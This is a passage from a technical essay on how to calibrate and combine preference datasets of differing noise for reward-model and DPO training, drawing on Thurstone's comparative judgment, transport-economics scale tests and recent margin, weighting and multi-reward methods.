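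Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, link a language model's judgments across search queries. For each query, the judge compares documents in groups of ten, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. Those scores rank the documents for one query but can't be compared with scores for another. The judge therefore also answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether its topic is relevant and whether it answers the query directly. These questions are the same for every query, so they serve as the shared items, and the documents act as the test takers:

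$$P(\text{document } i \text{ passes criterion } c) = \sigma\Big(\gamma_c\big(\tau_j\,\hat\theta_i + \alpha_j - \beta_c\big)\Big)$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the document's Bradley-Terry score on query $j$, $\gamma_c$ is the criterion's discrimination, and $\beta_c$ is its difficulty. The offset $\alpha_j$ shifts the scores for the query, and $\tau_j$ stretches or compresses them. Because $\tau_j$ is always positive, the order of the documents for a query doesn't change.

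On one collection of 649 queries, the stretching factor ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile to 2.72 at the 95th, so the same gap in Bradley-Terry scores could represent about three times as large a difference in relevance on one query as on another. A training method that treats equal score gaps as equal differences in relevance would not account for this variation without an outside standard.

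Schmidt and colleagues compared the results with 7,080 grades from 46 people who didn't see the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795 after calibration. The human graders answered questions much like the judge's criteria, which may have made agreement easier. The criteria ask about relevance, so the result doesn't show that a similar rubric would work for moral judgments, where people may disagree about the criteria themselves.

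The rise in correlation combines the effects of the offset and the stretching factor, so it doesn't show how much the stretching factor contributes on its own. Only the stretching factor would matter in preference training, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt and any offset cancels. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a shared rubric could also calibrate judgments on chatbot leaderboards, and that a model with several traits could separate qualities such as correctness and safety.

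### How training differs from taking a test

A test is meant to measure pupils without changing them, while training on a preference pair changes the model. This affects which pairs matter most. Information averages over the answers a pupil might give, but a preference pair comes with a fixed label. For a pair with a discrimination of 2, the two quantities compare as follows:

| Probability the model gives to the label | Information | Push on the model |
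|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.1 |

A pair's information is highest when the model is undecided about it, and equally low when the model is confidently right or confidently wrong. The training update a pair produces, however, keeps growing as the model gets more wrong. Choosing pairs with high information would therefore exclude many mislabeled pairs, but also pairs that could correct a confident mistake.

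Low discrimination also affects a test differently from a training run. Ten items with a discrimination of 0.5 leave a standard error of at least 1.26 in the estimate of a pupil's ability, and the error could go either way. Adding items makes the estimate more precise. In a training run that stops early, pairs with low discrimination consistently leave the model's preference too weak, and collecting more pairs doesn't remove this bias unless training also runs for longer.

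High discrimination doesn't show that an item measures the intended trait, so Ackerman and colleagues advise reviewing the content of the items before running any statistical analysis. The same advice applies to preference pairs, because a pair can discriminate just as strongly when the model distinguishes the two responses by an opening apology rather than by the intended value.

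## How do statisticians pool comparisons that differ in noise?

Statisticians estimate how noisy each source is and, at the same time, the preferences the sources share. They also test whether the sources do share those preferences. Most of the methods come from transport research, where planners wanted to combine records of trips people had taken with surveys about trips they might take.

### Equal differences and unequal votes

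In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Someone who compares the same two specimens many times won't always give the same answer. Thurstone reasoned that the excellence the person perceives in a specimen varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around a typical value. The standard deviation of that distribution is the specimen's "discriminal dispersion". The law is

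$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the specimens' typical values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their dispersions, and $r$ is the correlation between their fluctuations. The number $x_{12}$ is the share of votes for the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A share of 50 percent gives 0, and 76 percent gives 0.71.

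Suppose two specimens are one point apart and their fluctuations are unrelated. The better specimen wins 76 percent of the time if both dispersions are 1, but only 59 percent if both are 3. Different distances can also produce the same win rate. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes specimens A, B and C, each with 1.5 times the dispersion of the one before. The distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B, but B beats A and C beats B equally often, in 71 percent of judgments.

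Thurstone could estimate the dispersions because observers compared every specimen with every other many times. Five specimens form ten pairs, and the ten vote shares, one per pair, are enough to find the nine unknowns: four values, four dispersions and one correlation. The fifth specimen's value is set to zero and its dispersion to one, because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary.

The simplest version of the law assumes that all the dispersions are equal, so the chance that one specimen wins depends only on the difference in value. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) shows that replacing the normal distribution with the logistic one gives the Bradley-Terry model. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model therefore also assumes that all judgments are equally noisy.

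Thurstone also warned that vote shares of 99 and 55 percent aren't equally reliable measures of distance. A lopsided vote shows clearly which specimen is better but only roughly how much better. The law's weighting formula gives the 55 percent result almost nine times as much weight as a 99 percent result from the same number of votes.

### Why one dataset can't reveal its own scale

Economists use a similar model for choices between options with several attributes. Let $d$ be the difference between two options' attributes and $\beta$ the weights people put on them. The scale $\mu$ is larger when choices are less noisy:

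$$P(\text{first option chosen}) = \sigma(\mu\,\beta\cdot d)$$

Doubling the scale $\mu$ and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability the same, so researchers can estimate only the product $\mu\beta$ from the choices. They often say that they set the scale to 1, which, as Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, is just another way of saying that they estimate the product. Votes alone therefore can't distinguish erratic judges from people with weak preferences, and more data from the same source doesn't help.

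A second dataset makes it possible to compare scales. Suppose three sets of judges compare responses that differ in accuracy and brevity, and a separate model for each set gives these weights:

| Dataset | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | Chance that a response wins if it is 1 unit more accurate but 1.5 units less brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | 55% |
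| Third | 0.8 | 1.2 | 27% |

The second set of weights is 0.4 times the first. Both groups would give up two units of brevity for one of accuracy, so the second group may differ only in having made noisier judgments. Multiplying the first set of weights by a single number can't produce the third. The third group cares more about brevity than accuracy and usually chooses the other response. Extra noise can't explain that reversal, because it only pulls a preference toward 50 percent.

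### Estimating the scale and the weights together

In 1990 Ben-Akiva and Morikawa proposed estimating the relative scale and the shared weights at the same time, in work that includes *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*. For preference pairs, the log-likelihood of two datasets A and B is

$$\log L(\beta,\mu) = \sum_{n\in A}\log\sigma(\beta\cdot d_n) + \sum_{n\in B}\log\sigma(\mu\,\beta\cdot d_n)$$

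where $d_n$ is the chosen response's attributes minus the rejected one's. A's scale is fixed at 1, and $\mu$ is B's scale relative to it. The estimates are the values of $\beta$ and $\mu$ that make this sum as large as possible. If B is noisier, $\mu$ is below 1 and B's pairs have less influence on the shared weights. Either dataset can also have extra attributes with weights of their own.

Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to travelers choosing between train, bus and car. Records of actual trips couldn't show how many people would switch to upgraded trains that weren't running yet, so the researchers added a survey about hypothetical services. For business travelers, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was about 1,500 yen based on actual choices, about 400 based on survey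 answers, and 560 based on both combined. The survey's relative scale was 1.33, not significantly different from 1.

Ignoring a difference in scale can distort the weights. Suppose a developer merges equal numbers of pairs from the first and second datasets above and fits one ordinary model. In the first dataset, 90 percent of the pairs differ by one unit in accuracy and the rest by one unit in brevity. In the second, the proportions are reversed. The merged model gives accuracy a weight of 1.83 and brevity 0.46, a ratio of 4 to 1, although the ratio is 2 to 1 for both groups of judges. The merged model overweights accuracy relative to brevity because most of the evidence about accuracy comes from the more consistent judges. Preference datasets that each concentrate on one objective would produce the same distortion.

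Bradley and Daly, in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, found such a distortion in real data. About 300 bus commuters in Stockholm ranked nine versions of their service, and the researchers treated each position in the ranking as a separate source. Relative to the first choice, the scale fell to about 0.24 by the eighth. In a model with a single scale, avoiding a change of buses mattered about as much as a 20 percent shorter trip, but with separate scales it mattered 2.3 times as much. When the researchers repeated the analysis on simulated rankings with constant noise, the estimated scales all stayed close to 1, so the method hadn't created the pattern.

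They also studied Dutch train passengers who each made about 13 paired choices. The scale fell from 1 for the second choice to 0.37 for the twelfth, probably because people got tired. But the passengers saw the pairs in random order, so fatigue affected all attributes about equally and barely changed their relative weights. Annotators who label many responses in a row may tire too, which would matter most if all the pairs for one objective came late in each session.

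### Testing whether only the noise differs

Estimating $\mu$ makes sense only if the two sources have the same weights up to a scale. Swait and Louviere published a two-step test of this condition in 1993, and Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) use the same comparisons in *Discrete choice models*. The test needs four maximized log-likelihoods: $L_A$ and $L_B$ from separate models, $L_\mu$ from a joint model with a free scale, and $L_1$ from a joint model with $\mu = 1$.

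$$\Lambda_1 = 2\,(L_A + L_B - L_\mu), \qquad \Lambda_2 = 2\,(L_\mu - L_1)$$

The first statistic measures how much worse the model fits the data when the weights must be proportional across sources. With $K$ shared weights, it follows a chi-squared distribution with $K - 1$ degrees of freedom if the weights are proportional. A value that is too large means the sources reflect different values, and the researcher shouldn't pool them. Otherwise, the second statistic, which has one degree of freedom, tests whether their scales differ.

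Suppose each dataset in the table has 400 pairs, half differing by one unit in accuracy and half by one unit in brevity, and the votes match the weights exactly. With two shared weights, both steps have one degree of freedom and a 5 percent threshold of 3.84. For the first and second datasets, $\Lambda_1$ is 0 and $\Lambda_2$ is about 30, so the datasets differ only in scale. For the first and third, $\Lambda_1$ is about 14, so the datasets differ in their values. The joint model's best fit to the first and third has a scale of 0.64 and weights of 1.69 and 1.27, which match neither dataset well.

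Morikawa and colleagues report log-likelihoods that allow the same calculation for their rail data. $\Lambda_1$ is 14.3, above the threshold of 7.8 for four shared weights, so the actual choices and the survey answers seem to differ in more than noise. The values of 1,500 and 400 yen are consistent with this. The 14.3 somewhat overstates the evidence, because the same people answered several survey questions. Still, a relative scale near 1 doesn't show that two sources agree.

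Passing the test doesn't prove that the sources agree either. Davis and colleagues simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing among options with four attributes. The first group cared about all four, and the second about only two. The test did not reject the hypothesis that the groups had the same preferences, with a p-value of 0.9995 and a scale of 0.32 for the second group. At that scale, the predicted weights on the attributes the second group ignored were 0.04 and −0.04. The estimates happened to be 0.03 and −0.04, even though the true weights were zero. When the scale is low, all the weights are small, so a small weight is hard to tell from zero.

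In a survey about protecting marine wildlife, the same researchers separated out 68 people who seemed to have answered at random. The test didn't reject the hypothesis that these people had the same preferences as the other 250 (p = 0.08). Their estimated scale was 0.00000002, so small that any set of weights would predict random choices. A preference dataset with meaningless labels could pass the test in the same way. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend reporting every group's scale along with its rescaled weights, so that readers can see when a group's choices are close to random.

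Helveston and colleagues, in *Pooling SP and RP Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, find that the test can also wrongly reject pooling when the records of actual choices cover only a few different sets of options.

*Combining sources of preference data* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) sets the test in a more general framework, in which noise can vary in more ways than between two sources. For example, *A Comparison of Elasticities Derived from Multinomial Logit, Nested Logit and Heteroscedastic* (Hensher and Louviere, 1998) gave each mode of transport its own scale within each source. In the survey data, the forecast reduction in driving alone from a 1 percent rise in fuel cost was 0.80 percent with one scale ratio between the sources, but 0.47 percent with a scale for each mode. A preference dataset could similarly have one scale for coding prompts and another for moral questions,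 but each additional scale needs enough comparisons to estimate it.

### Datasets with nothing in common

Pooling also requires some overlap between the datasets. Cattelan gives the example of two taste tests. A researcher could analyze both tests together if people rated each drink on a fixed scale, but if people only compared drinks in pairs, the researcher can combine the tests only if they share at least one drink. Otherwise the votes would look the same whether or not every drink in one test was better than every drink in the other.

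One shared drink fixes the scale's zero point but not its unit. If the tasters in the second test were more erratic, the researcher also needs a difference that both tests measured, such as the gap between two shared drinks. Any offset cancels in preference training, so the developer needs to fix only the unit.

Suppose the harmlessness dataset gives caution a weight of 2.0, the helpfulness dataset gives thoroughness a weight of 0.5, and neither measures the other's attribute. Perhaps people care four times as much about a unit of caution as about a unit of thoroughness, or perhaps they care equally about both and the helpfulness judges were four times as noisy. For any value of $\mu$, the joint model can set the weight on thoroughness to $0.5/\mu$ on the harmlessness scale and fit the data equally well.

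Bridging comparisons can resolve this. The developer collects judgments under the helpfulness procedure on pairs that differ by one unit in caution. If the judges choose the more cautious response 62 percent of the time, their weight on caution is 0.5, a quarter of the weight in the harmlessness data. If noise is the only difference between the procedures, $\mu$ is 0.25 and thoroughness has a weight of 2.0 on the common scale. If the judges choose the more cautious response 88 percent of the time, the two procedures are equally noisy and people care less about thoroughness than about caution.

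This kind of estimate needs many votes. With 100 independent votes, the 95 percent interval for the weight on thoroughness would run from about 1.1 to 10, even if the developer knew the original weights exactly. With 1,000 votes, it would run from 1.6 to 2.7.

Bridging comparisons on caution alone can't show whether the helpfulness judges are noisier or just care less about caution. With one shared weight, the first step of the test has no degrees of freedom, so Bradley and Daly ask for at least two. Suppose the harmlessness data also give factual accuracy a weight of 1.2. If noise is the only difference, the helpfulness judges should give it a weight of 0.3 and choose the more accurate response 57 percent of the time. If they choose it 75 percent of the time, they differ in their values too.

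### When judges want different things

So far every judge in a dataset has had the same weights. When judges' weights differ, noise is much harder to distinguish from taste. One judge might have weights of 2.0 and 1.0 and another 0.8 and 0.4. The second may be more careless, or may care less about both qualities. Several researchers have tried to separate these explanations by modeling each judge with a random scale as well as random weights.

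Hess and Rose argue that a person's scale can't be separated from their weights, because only the product of the two can be estimated from the data. A model with correlated random weights can already describe any pattern in those products. If adding a random scale improves the fit, that may be because the product of two random quantities has a more flexible distribution.

Hess and Rose demonstrated this with 17,020 choices between faster and cheaper routes by 2,197 people in Denmark. With normally distributed weights, adding a random scale improved the log-likelihood by 307, which past researchers would have taken as strong evidence that some people chose more erratically than others. With lognormal distributions for both the weights and the scale, the improvement fell to 3, and the estimated spread of the scale wasn't significantly different from zero. The random scale no longer made the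 model more flexible, because the product of two lognormal quantities is also lognormal.

The objection doesn't rule out comparing scales between known groups. Hess and Rose say it doesn't apply to models that link the scale to something measured, such as the dataset a choice came from. They add that a difference in scale may still partly reflect differences in taste that the model leaves out.

This could happen with a mixed group of annotators. Suppose half of them care only about accuracy, with a weight of 2.0, and the other half care only about brevity, with a weight of 1.0. On pairs that differ in one quality, the group behaves as if its weights were 0.80 and 0.47. These weights are almost identical to those of the noisy second dataset in the earlier table, even though these annotators are no more erratic than the judges in the first dataset. Thurstone excluded such cases in 1927, when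 he called the law safe for groups of judges unless they were "split in some curious way". Repeated judgments from each annotator would reveal the split, because half would consistently choose by accuracy and the other half by brevity.

A difference in scale can also be harder to detect when the model allows for differences between individuals. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, modeled Australian commuters' differing tastes and the links between repeated answers from the same person. They found no significant difference in scale between surveys and actual trips, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. The survey's relative scale for car travel was 2.96, with a t-ratio of only 0.89.

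### Which assumptions fail for neural reward models

A neural reward model doesn't have a short list of weights to compare. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a Bradley-Terry model in which one function scores every combination of prompt and response. If the network can recognize which dataset a prompt comes from, it can shrink all its scores on the noisier dataset without any scale parameter. $L_\mu$ and $L_1$ are then equal, and the second step of the test finds no difference in scale, even though the scores still contain one.

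Thurstone's method also relies on many votes for each pair, whereas reward-model datasets usually compare each response once. The network has to estimate how consistent the judges are from other pairs that it treats as similar. If it can't detect the differences that the judges based their choices on, it models those choices as random. This would happen if the judges compared two answers to a multiplication problem and the network couldn't multiply. The estimated scale therefore depends on the network as well as the judges, and a more capable network could estimate a higher scale from the same labels.

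The shared function also hides missing links between datasets. Fang and colleagues explain that a single ranking requires a connected set of comparisons, in which a chain of pairs links every object to every other. A reward model scores all responses even without that chain, which is the problem of low connectivity that Pukdee and colleagues describe.

Statisticians also usually assume that which objects get compared doesn't depend on their worth. Dataset builders often break this assumption by keeping only pairs with a wide rating gap. When a judge model's labels are perfectly consistent, the best-fitting scale is infinite. The chi-squared thresholds don't apply either, because they require models that have reached their maximum likelihood and have few parameters for the amount of data. Reward models often have billions of parameters, and developers usually stop training them early. Early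 stopping also means that two models can have different scales just because one trained for longer.

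## How could preference datasets be calibrated before they are mixed?

A developer could use each dataset to estimate how noisy its judgments are, correct for the differences, and then make a separate value judgment about how much each objective should count. Most existing methods make both adjustments at once, so a developer may not know whether a method has corrected for noise or changed the model's priorities.

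### When the easier dataset should keep its lead

Suppose 99 percent of judges prefer a warning over instructions for poisoning a neighbor, while 60 percent prefer a thorough recipe over a brief one. The poisoning preference should probably influence the model more, since people agree on it partly because the stakes are high. Making the two preferences equally strong would discard information from the judges.

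Agreement isn't a reliable guide to how much a comparison matters, though. Nearly everyone rejects a trivial misspelling, while people may split evenly over whether to tell a dying father a painful secret.

Giving every dataset equal influence is also a value judgment, because it assumes that the objectives matter equally. The result depends on how the developer divides the data. If there are two datasets and the developer splits the harmlessness one into separate sets for violence and privacy, harmlessness gets two-thirds of the influence instead of half.

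Calibration is most justified when the model learns one dataset's preferences more strongly for reasons unrelated to what people want. That dataset's judges may have been more careful, or its rejected responses may have come from a much worse model. Training may also have stopped before the model learned to distinguish similar responses in the other dataset. Without calibration, the model's priorities would depend on these accidents. But if both sets of judges were equally consistent and the model has fully learned both datasets, the remaining difference in strength reflects the judges' preferences, and calibration would distort it.

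Developers can write down their priorities separately from the data, which lets people dispute them, whereas a priority that arises from uneven difficulty may go unnoticed. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a rule for choosing between a safety score and a helpfulness score during reinforcement learning. The rule uses the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise it uses the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test, 89 percent of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe responses.

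### Adding a margin to the loss

Meta also used the strength of each preference when it trained those reward models. Annotators marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and the loss subtracted a margin $m$ that was larger for clearer preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

At the start of training, a margin of 3 raises a pair's gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.95, and the weight falls back to 0.5 only when the score gap reaches 3. The margin therefore gives clear preferences more influence on training. In a mixture, it would further increase the influence of whichever dataset had more of them. Meta avoided this by training separate reward models for safety and helpfulness.

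*Llama 2* reports that the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on clear preferences. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later dropped the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

Ratings are also an unreliable source of margins, because two annotators who agree on the better response may still rate the difference differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, instead ask a judge which of two preferences is stronger. The model's margin on the weaker pair then becomes the target for the stronger one:

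$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

If the margins are 1.0 and 0.8, the stronger pair has a gradient weight of 0.45, compared with 0.27 under ordinary DPO. The researchers treat the weaker margin as a constant during training, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also cap this margin, which keeps training stable.

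They chose the comparisons in two ways. In random sampling, they paired preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the pair. In iterative sampling, they compared each preference with two weaker ones, so weak and strong preferences filled that role equally often. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B trained on UltraFeedback, averaged over six runs. Accuracy is the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs ranked correctly, and win rate is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

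| Method | Accuracy | Win rate | RewardBench safety | RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2 | 11.7 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| DPO with margins from ratings | 71.9 | 12.4 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Random sampling | 71.1 | 14.2 | 81.9 | 76.4 |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0 | 12.3 | 81.3 | 69.8 |

With iterative sampling, the model ranked far more held-out pairs correctly than with random sampling, but it wrote worse responses and did worst on reasoning. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to noisy weak preferences. Giving weak pairs equal weight can therefore improve accuracy on similar pairs without improving the model's responses.

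The two preferences in a comparison needn't share a prompt, so a developer could measure relative importance directly by asking whether a preference from the harmlessness set is stronger than one from the helpfulness set. However, the researchers compared only preferences within UltraFeedback, and people may find it hard to weigh a dangerous answer against a slightly incomplete one.

### Amplifying close preferences

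Where random sampling favors strong preferences, Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, amplifies weak ones. A reward model first estimates the gap $h$ between the chosen and rejected responses. The DPO loss on the pair is then multiplied by

$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

The number $c$ is above 1 when the gap is narrow and below 1 when it is wide. Suppose 62 percent of judges prefer the first of two responses, so the true gap between them is 0.5, and $c$ is 4. Labels that favor the first response get a weight of 1.42, and labels that favor the second get 0.32. After full training, the model prefers the first response as if 88 percent of judges had chosen it.

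This correction is right if careless judging shrank the gap to a quarter of its true size. But if people really do prefer the response only narrowly, the correction turns a slight preference into a confident one. The formula is the same in both cases, so the developer needs to know the dataset's scale before choosing $c$.

Rho tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method's wins against ordinary DPO exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 points. By the same measure, a version that only amplified narrow gaps beat the untrained model by 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for ordinary DPO and 48 to 52 for a version that only weakened wide gaps. Amplification therefore accounts for most of the benefit on this task.

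This seems to conflict with the results on random sampling, but the weights also reduce the influence of labels that contradict the reward model's scores, so some of the gain may come from removing errors. The gain may also depend on how well the reward model ranks close pairs, where reward models are least accurate.

The formula gives very large weights to labels that the reward model strongly disagrees with. When $h$ is −10 and $c$ is 0.5, for example, the weight is about 147. Rho therefore sets the weight to 1 when the disagreement is that strong. In a test where 30 percent of the training pairs had reversed labels, all on pairs with wide gaps, this limit kept the gradients about as stable as in ordinary DPO. But the wrong labels still had their ordinary influence on training, so stable gradients don't show that the model learned the right preferences.

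### Learning strength from how people judge

Researchers can estimate how strong a preference is without asking annotators to rate it, because people tend to decide faster and agree with each other more often when one response is clearly better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses either response time or agreement to rank comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. It ranks only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by the same annotator, because a slow reader would otherwise seem to have weak preferences about everything.

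Let $s_1,\dots,s_k$ be the reward model's score gaps for the comparisons in one group, in that order. Training maximizes

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}+e^{s_{j+1}}+\dots+e^{s_k}+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with no preference, which is always ranked last and so pushes every gap above zero. With a single comparison, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. With two, it gives a probability of 0.49 when the stronger preference has a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, and 0.22 when the gaps are swapped. Ordinary reward-model training would score both cases equally.

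In simulations with known preferences, Kaufmann and colleagues matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 61 to 83 percent of the data. They also report gains on language data, where they used agreement between annotators. The response times in their tests were simulated, and real ones could mislead a developer. For example, refusals are often short, so annotators may read harmlessness pairs quickly and appear to have strong preferences about them.

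Ranking within groups also limits how well the method can calibrate datasets. If no group contains both harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, the rankings can't show which objective's preferences are stronger. Having annotators judge both kinds of pair in one session could make the two comparable, if the developer accounts for length.

*ResponseRank* also introduces the Pearson distance correlation, which would help check a calibration. It compares the sizes of the predicted differences between responses with the sizes of the true ones, regardless of which response the model prefers. A model can therefore rank almost every pair correctly and still score poorly. Real datasets don't include the true differences, so researchers can only approximate the measure.

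### Weighting pairs toward a target set

A developer can also use a small, trusted dataset to set how much each training pair counts. Meta chose its data proportions by trial and error. It trained its safety reward model on 90 percent safety data and 10 percent helpfulness data, and *Llama 2* reports that the helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, automate this choice. They give each training pair $z_i$ a weight $w_i$, and look for the weights that minimize the loss on a target set after training:

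$$\min_{w\ge 0}\; L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta(w)\big), \qquad \theta(w) \approx \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

To find suitable weights for the data, researchers calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the target loss at the end of training. They then lower the weights that raise the loss, increase those that reduce it, and train again.

They trained a small reward model on about 156,000 human comparisons from LMArena, with science, mathematics and coding pairs as the target. Weighting the comparisons lowered the loss on new pairs of that kind from 0.663 to 0.557, where guessing gives 0.693. It also undid most of the damage from adding comparisons that the site had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. In another test, adding 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini to 45,000 human ones didn't help without weighting, but with weighting the combination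 beat either source alone. A simple rule that predicts weights from the text of a pair transferred from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion.

The target set determines which data count as good. If it consists mostly of cautious answers, the method will favor pairs that teach caution, and we can't use its success on that same set to judge whether favoring caution was right.

Even a target set with equal numbers of pairs for each objective may favor the easier one. Ignoring a near-unanimous preference raises the loss far more than ignoring a divided one, so weights chosen to minimize the average loss would favor the clearer preference. A developer could avoid this by measuring how close the model's loss on each objective is to the lowest possible for that objective. Driss and colleagues didn't test the method on competing values.

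### Putting separate rewards on one scale

If each objective has its own reward model, a developer can adjust their scores after training so that the model with the widest spread of scores doesn't dominate the combined reward.

*GDPO* standardizes each reward within the group of responses to a prompt, multiplies it by the developer's weight, and then adds the results. For reward $k$ and response $j$,

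$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

A final step standardizes these totals across the batch. The method also preserves information that GRPO loses. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one response fails both. GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one or both. Before the final step, *GDPO* gives it 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both.

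Standardizing within each group can also exaggerate trivial differences. Two harmless recipes might have harmlessness scores of 0.98 and 0.99. After standardization, their scores are as far apart as those of a dangerous answer scored 0 and a safe one scored 1. A tiny error in the harmlessness score could then outweigh a real difference in helpfulness. Dividing by one fixed standard deviation for all prompts would avoid this.

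Standardization also doesn't stop the model from learning the easy objective first. In NVIDIA's experiments with mathematics problems, models learned within about 100 training steps to keep their answers short, and correctness fell at first. Reducing the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct, which puts correctness first, worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on the test from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

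Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, leave the final priorities to the user. A prompt to their model, MAESTRO, begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and training rewards the model according to those percentages. A second process chooses which percentages to practice, and favors the ones on which the model currently does worst:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[w\cdot J(\theta)\big]$$

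Here $w$ contains the percentages, $J$ is the model's average reward on each objective when given $w$, and $\text{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a distribution over possible percentages.

When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the trained model lists some if told to be fully helpful and refuses if told to be fully harmless. At 50 percent each, it lists animals and adds advice about licenses and local laws. On two assistant datasets and one summarization dataset, MAESTRO covered a wider range of good trade-offs than the other methods on most tasks, and it needed less than half the computing time of any other method. No fixed distribution of percentages worked well everywhere. For example, one that concentrated on even mixtures did well for harmlessness and helpfulness but poorly for humor and helpfulness.

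Lee and colleagues choose the percentages by comparing how responses rank on each objective, so a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate the choice. But the language model still trains on the raw rewards. "Fifty percent harmless" therefore means 50 percent of whatever scale the harmlessness reward model uses, and a developer would need to calibrate the scores before the percentages could be taken literally.

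### How a threshold changes the mix

Many developers drop pairs whose rating gap is below a threshold. This changes both what the remaining pairs compare and how difficult they are. Tsai and colleagues varied the threshold in Direct Nash Optimization, where GPT-4o rates its own response and several from the model in training on a scale from 0 to 6. The middle three columns show which model wrote the chosen and rejected responses.

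| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Model over model | Model over GPT-4o | GPT-4o over model | Average rating of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 53% | 17% | 30% | 3.70 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 35% | 27% | 38% | 2.01 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 14% | 51% | 35% | 0.92 |

With a minimum gap of 1, most pairs compare two of the model's own responses. With a minimum of 5, only one in seven does, and half of the pairs teach the model to prefer its own response to GPT-4o's. Part of this shift may come from the standard selection procedure, which accepts a smaller gap when the model's response beats GPT-4o's.

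Length-controlled win rates stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 percent for all five thresholds tested, even though the largest threshold kept barely 1 percent as many pairs as the smallest. Each result comes from a single run. Tsai and colleagues also limited the number of training steps, so the large datasets may not have shown their full benefit. Models with similar overall win rates could also have learned different things.

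### A proposed procedure

The tools above could be combined as follows. This procedure is a proposal, not an established method.

1. Choose anchor pairs that differ in at least two qualities, and collect repeated judgments on them under each dataset's procedure.
2. Estimate the datasets' relative scale, and check that noise is the only difference between their judges.
3. Collect more votes on the pairs with narrow gaps, to separate noisy pairs from subtle but reliable ones.
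4. Check whether surface cues predict the labels.
5. Choose the weight of each objective, and write down the reasons.
6. Train a reward model for each objective, put their scores on one scale, apply the weights, and train the language model.
7. Report accuracy for each objective and each level of difficulty.

Suppose a developer has 400 harmlessness pairs and 400 helpfulness pairs, with one vote on each. The harmlessness set has 300 pairs with wide rating gaps and 100 with narrow ones, and the helpfulness set has 100 wide and 300 narrow. Dropping all the narrow pairs would turn an even mixture into one with three harmlessness pairs for every helpfulness pair.

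*Anchor pairs and scale.* The developer instead chooses 40 anchor pairs. Half differ mainly in caution and half in factual accuracy. Each anchor gets 25 votes under each procedure, or 2,000 votes in total, with these invented results:

| Preferred response | Harmlessness procedure | Helpfulness procedure | Ratio of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more cautious one | 88% | 73% | 0.50 |
| The more accurate one | 77% | 65% | 0.51 |

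Both ratios are about 0.5, so the helpfulness judges seem to have the same preferences but half the scale. If the votes are independent, the 95 percent interval for the scale runs from about 0.4 to 0.6. Ratios of 0.5 and 1.2 would have suggested that the judges had different preferences.

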